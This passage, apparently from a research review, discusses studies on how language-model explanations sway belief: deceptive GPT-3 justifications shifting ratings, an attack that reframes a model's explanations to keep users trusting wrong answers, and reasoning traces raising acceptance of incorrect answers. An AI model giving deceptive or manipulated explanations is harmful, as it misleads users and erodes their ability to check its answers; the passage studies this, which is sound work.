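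The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but they had not planned this comparison. Honest explanations also had less room to shift the ratings of participants who already leaned towards the truth. One of the printed trivia examples is also wrong. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true, but flight recorders are bright orange, so the supposedly deceptive explanation was correct. This error does not affect the results above, which concern headlines.

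These explanations were about facts in the world, not about how GPT-3 worked, so the experiment shows how false justifications affect belief, not whether people can detect unfaithful explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studies a similar danger, in which an attacker reframes a language model's explanations to keep users' trust in wrong answers. Users reported nearly the same trust in ordinary and manipulated explanations, although the manipulated ones accompanied incorrect answers.

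Explanations can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to deceive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check a language model's answers. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer, and others saw an explanation written afterwards. Both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the Bayesian terms above, the explanations were persuasive without being evidence. Only a format that gave arguments both for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer who wanted only to increase trust would have little reason to include the arguments against.
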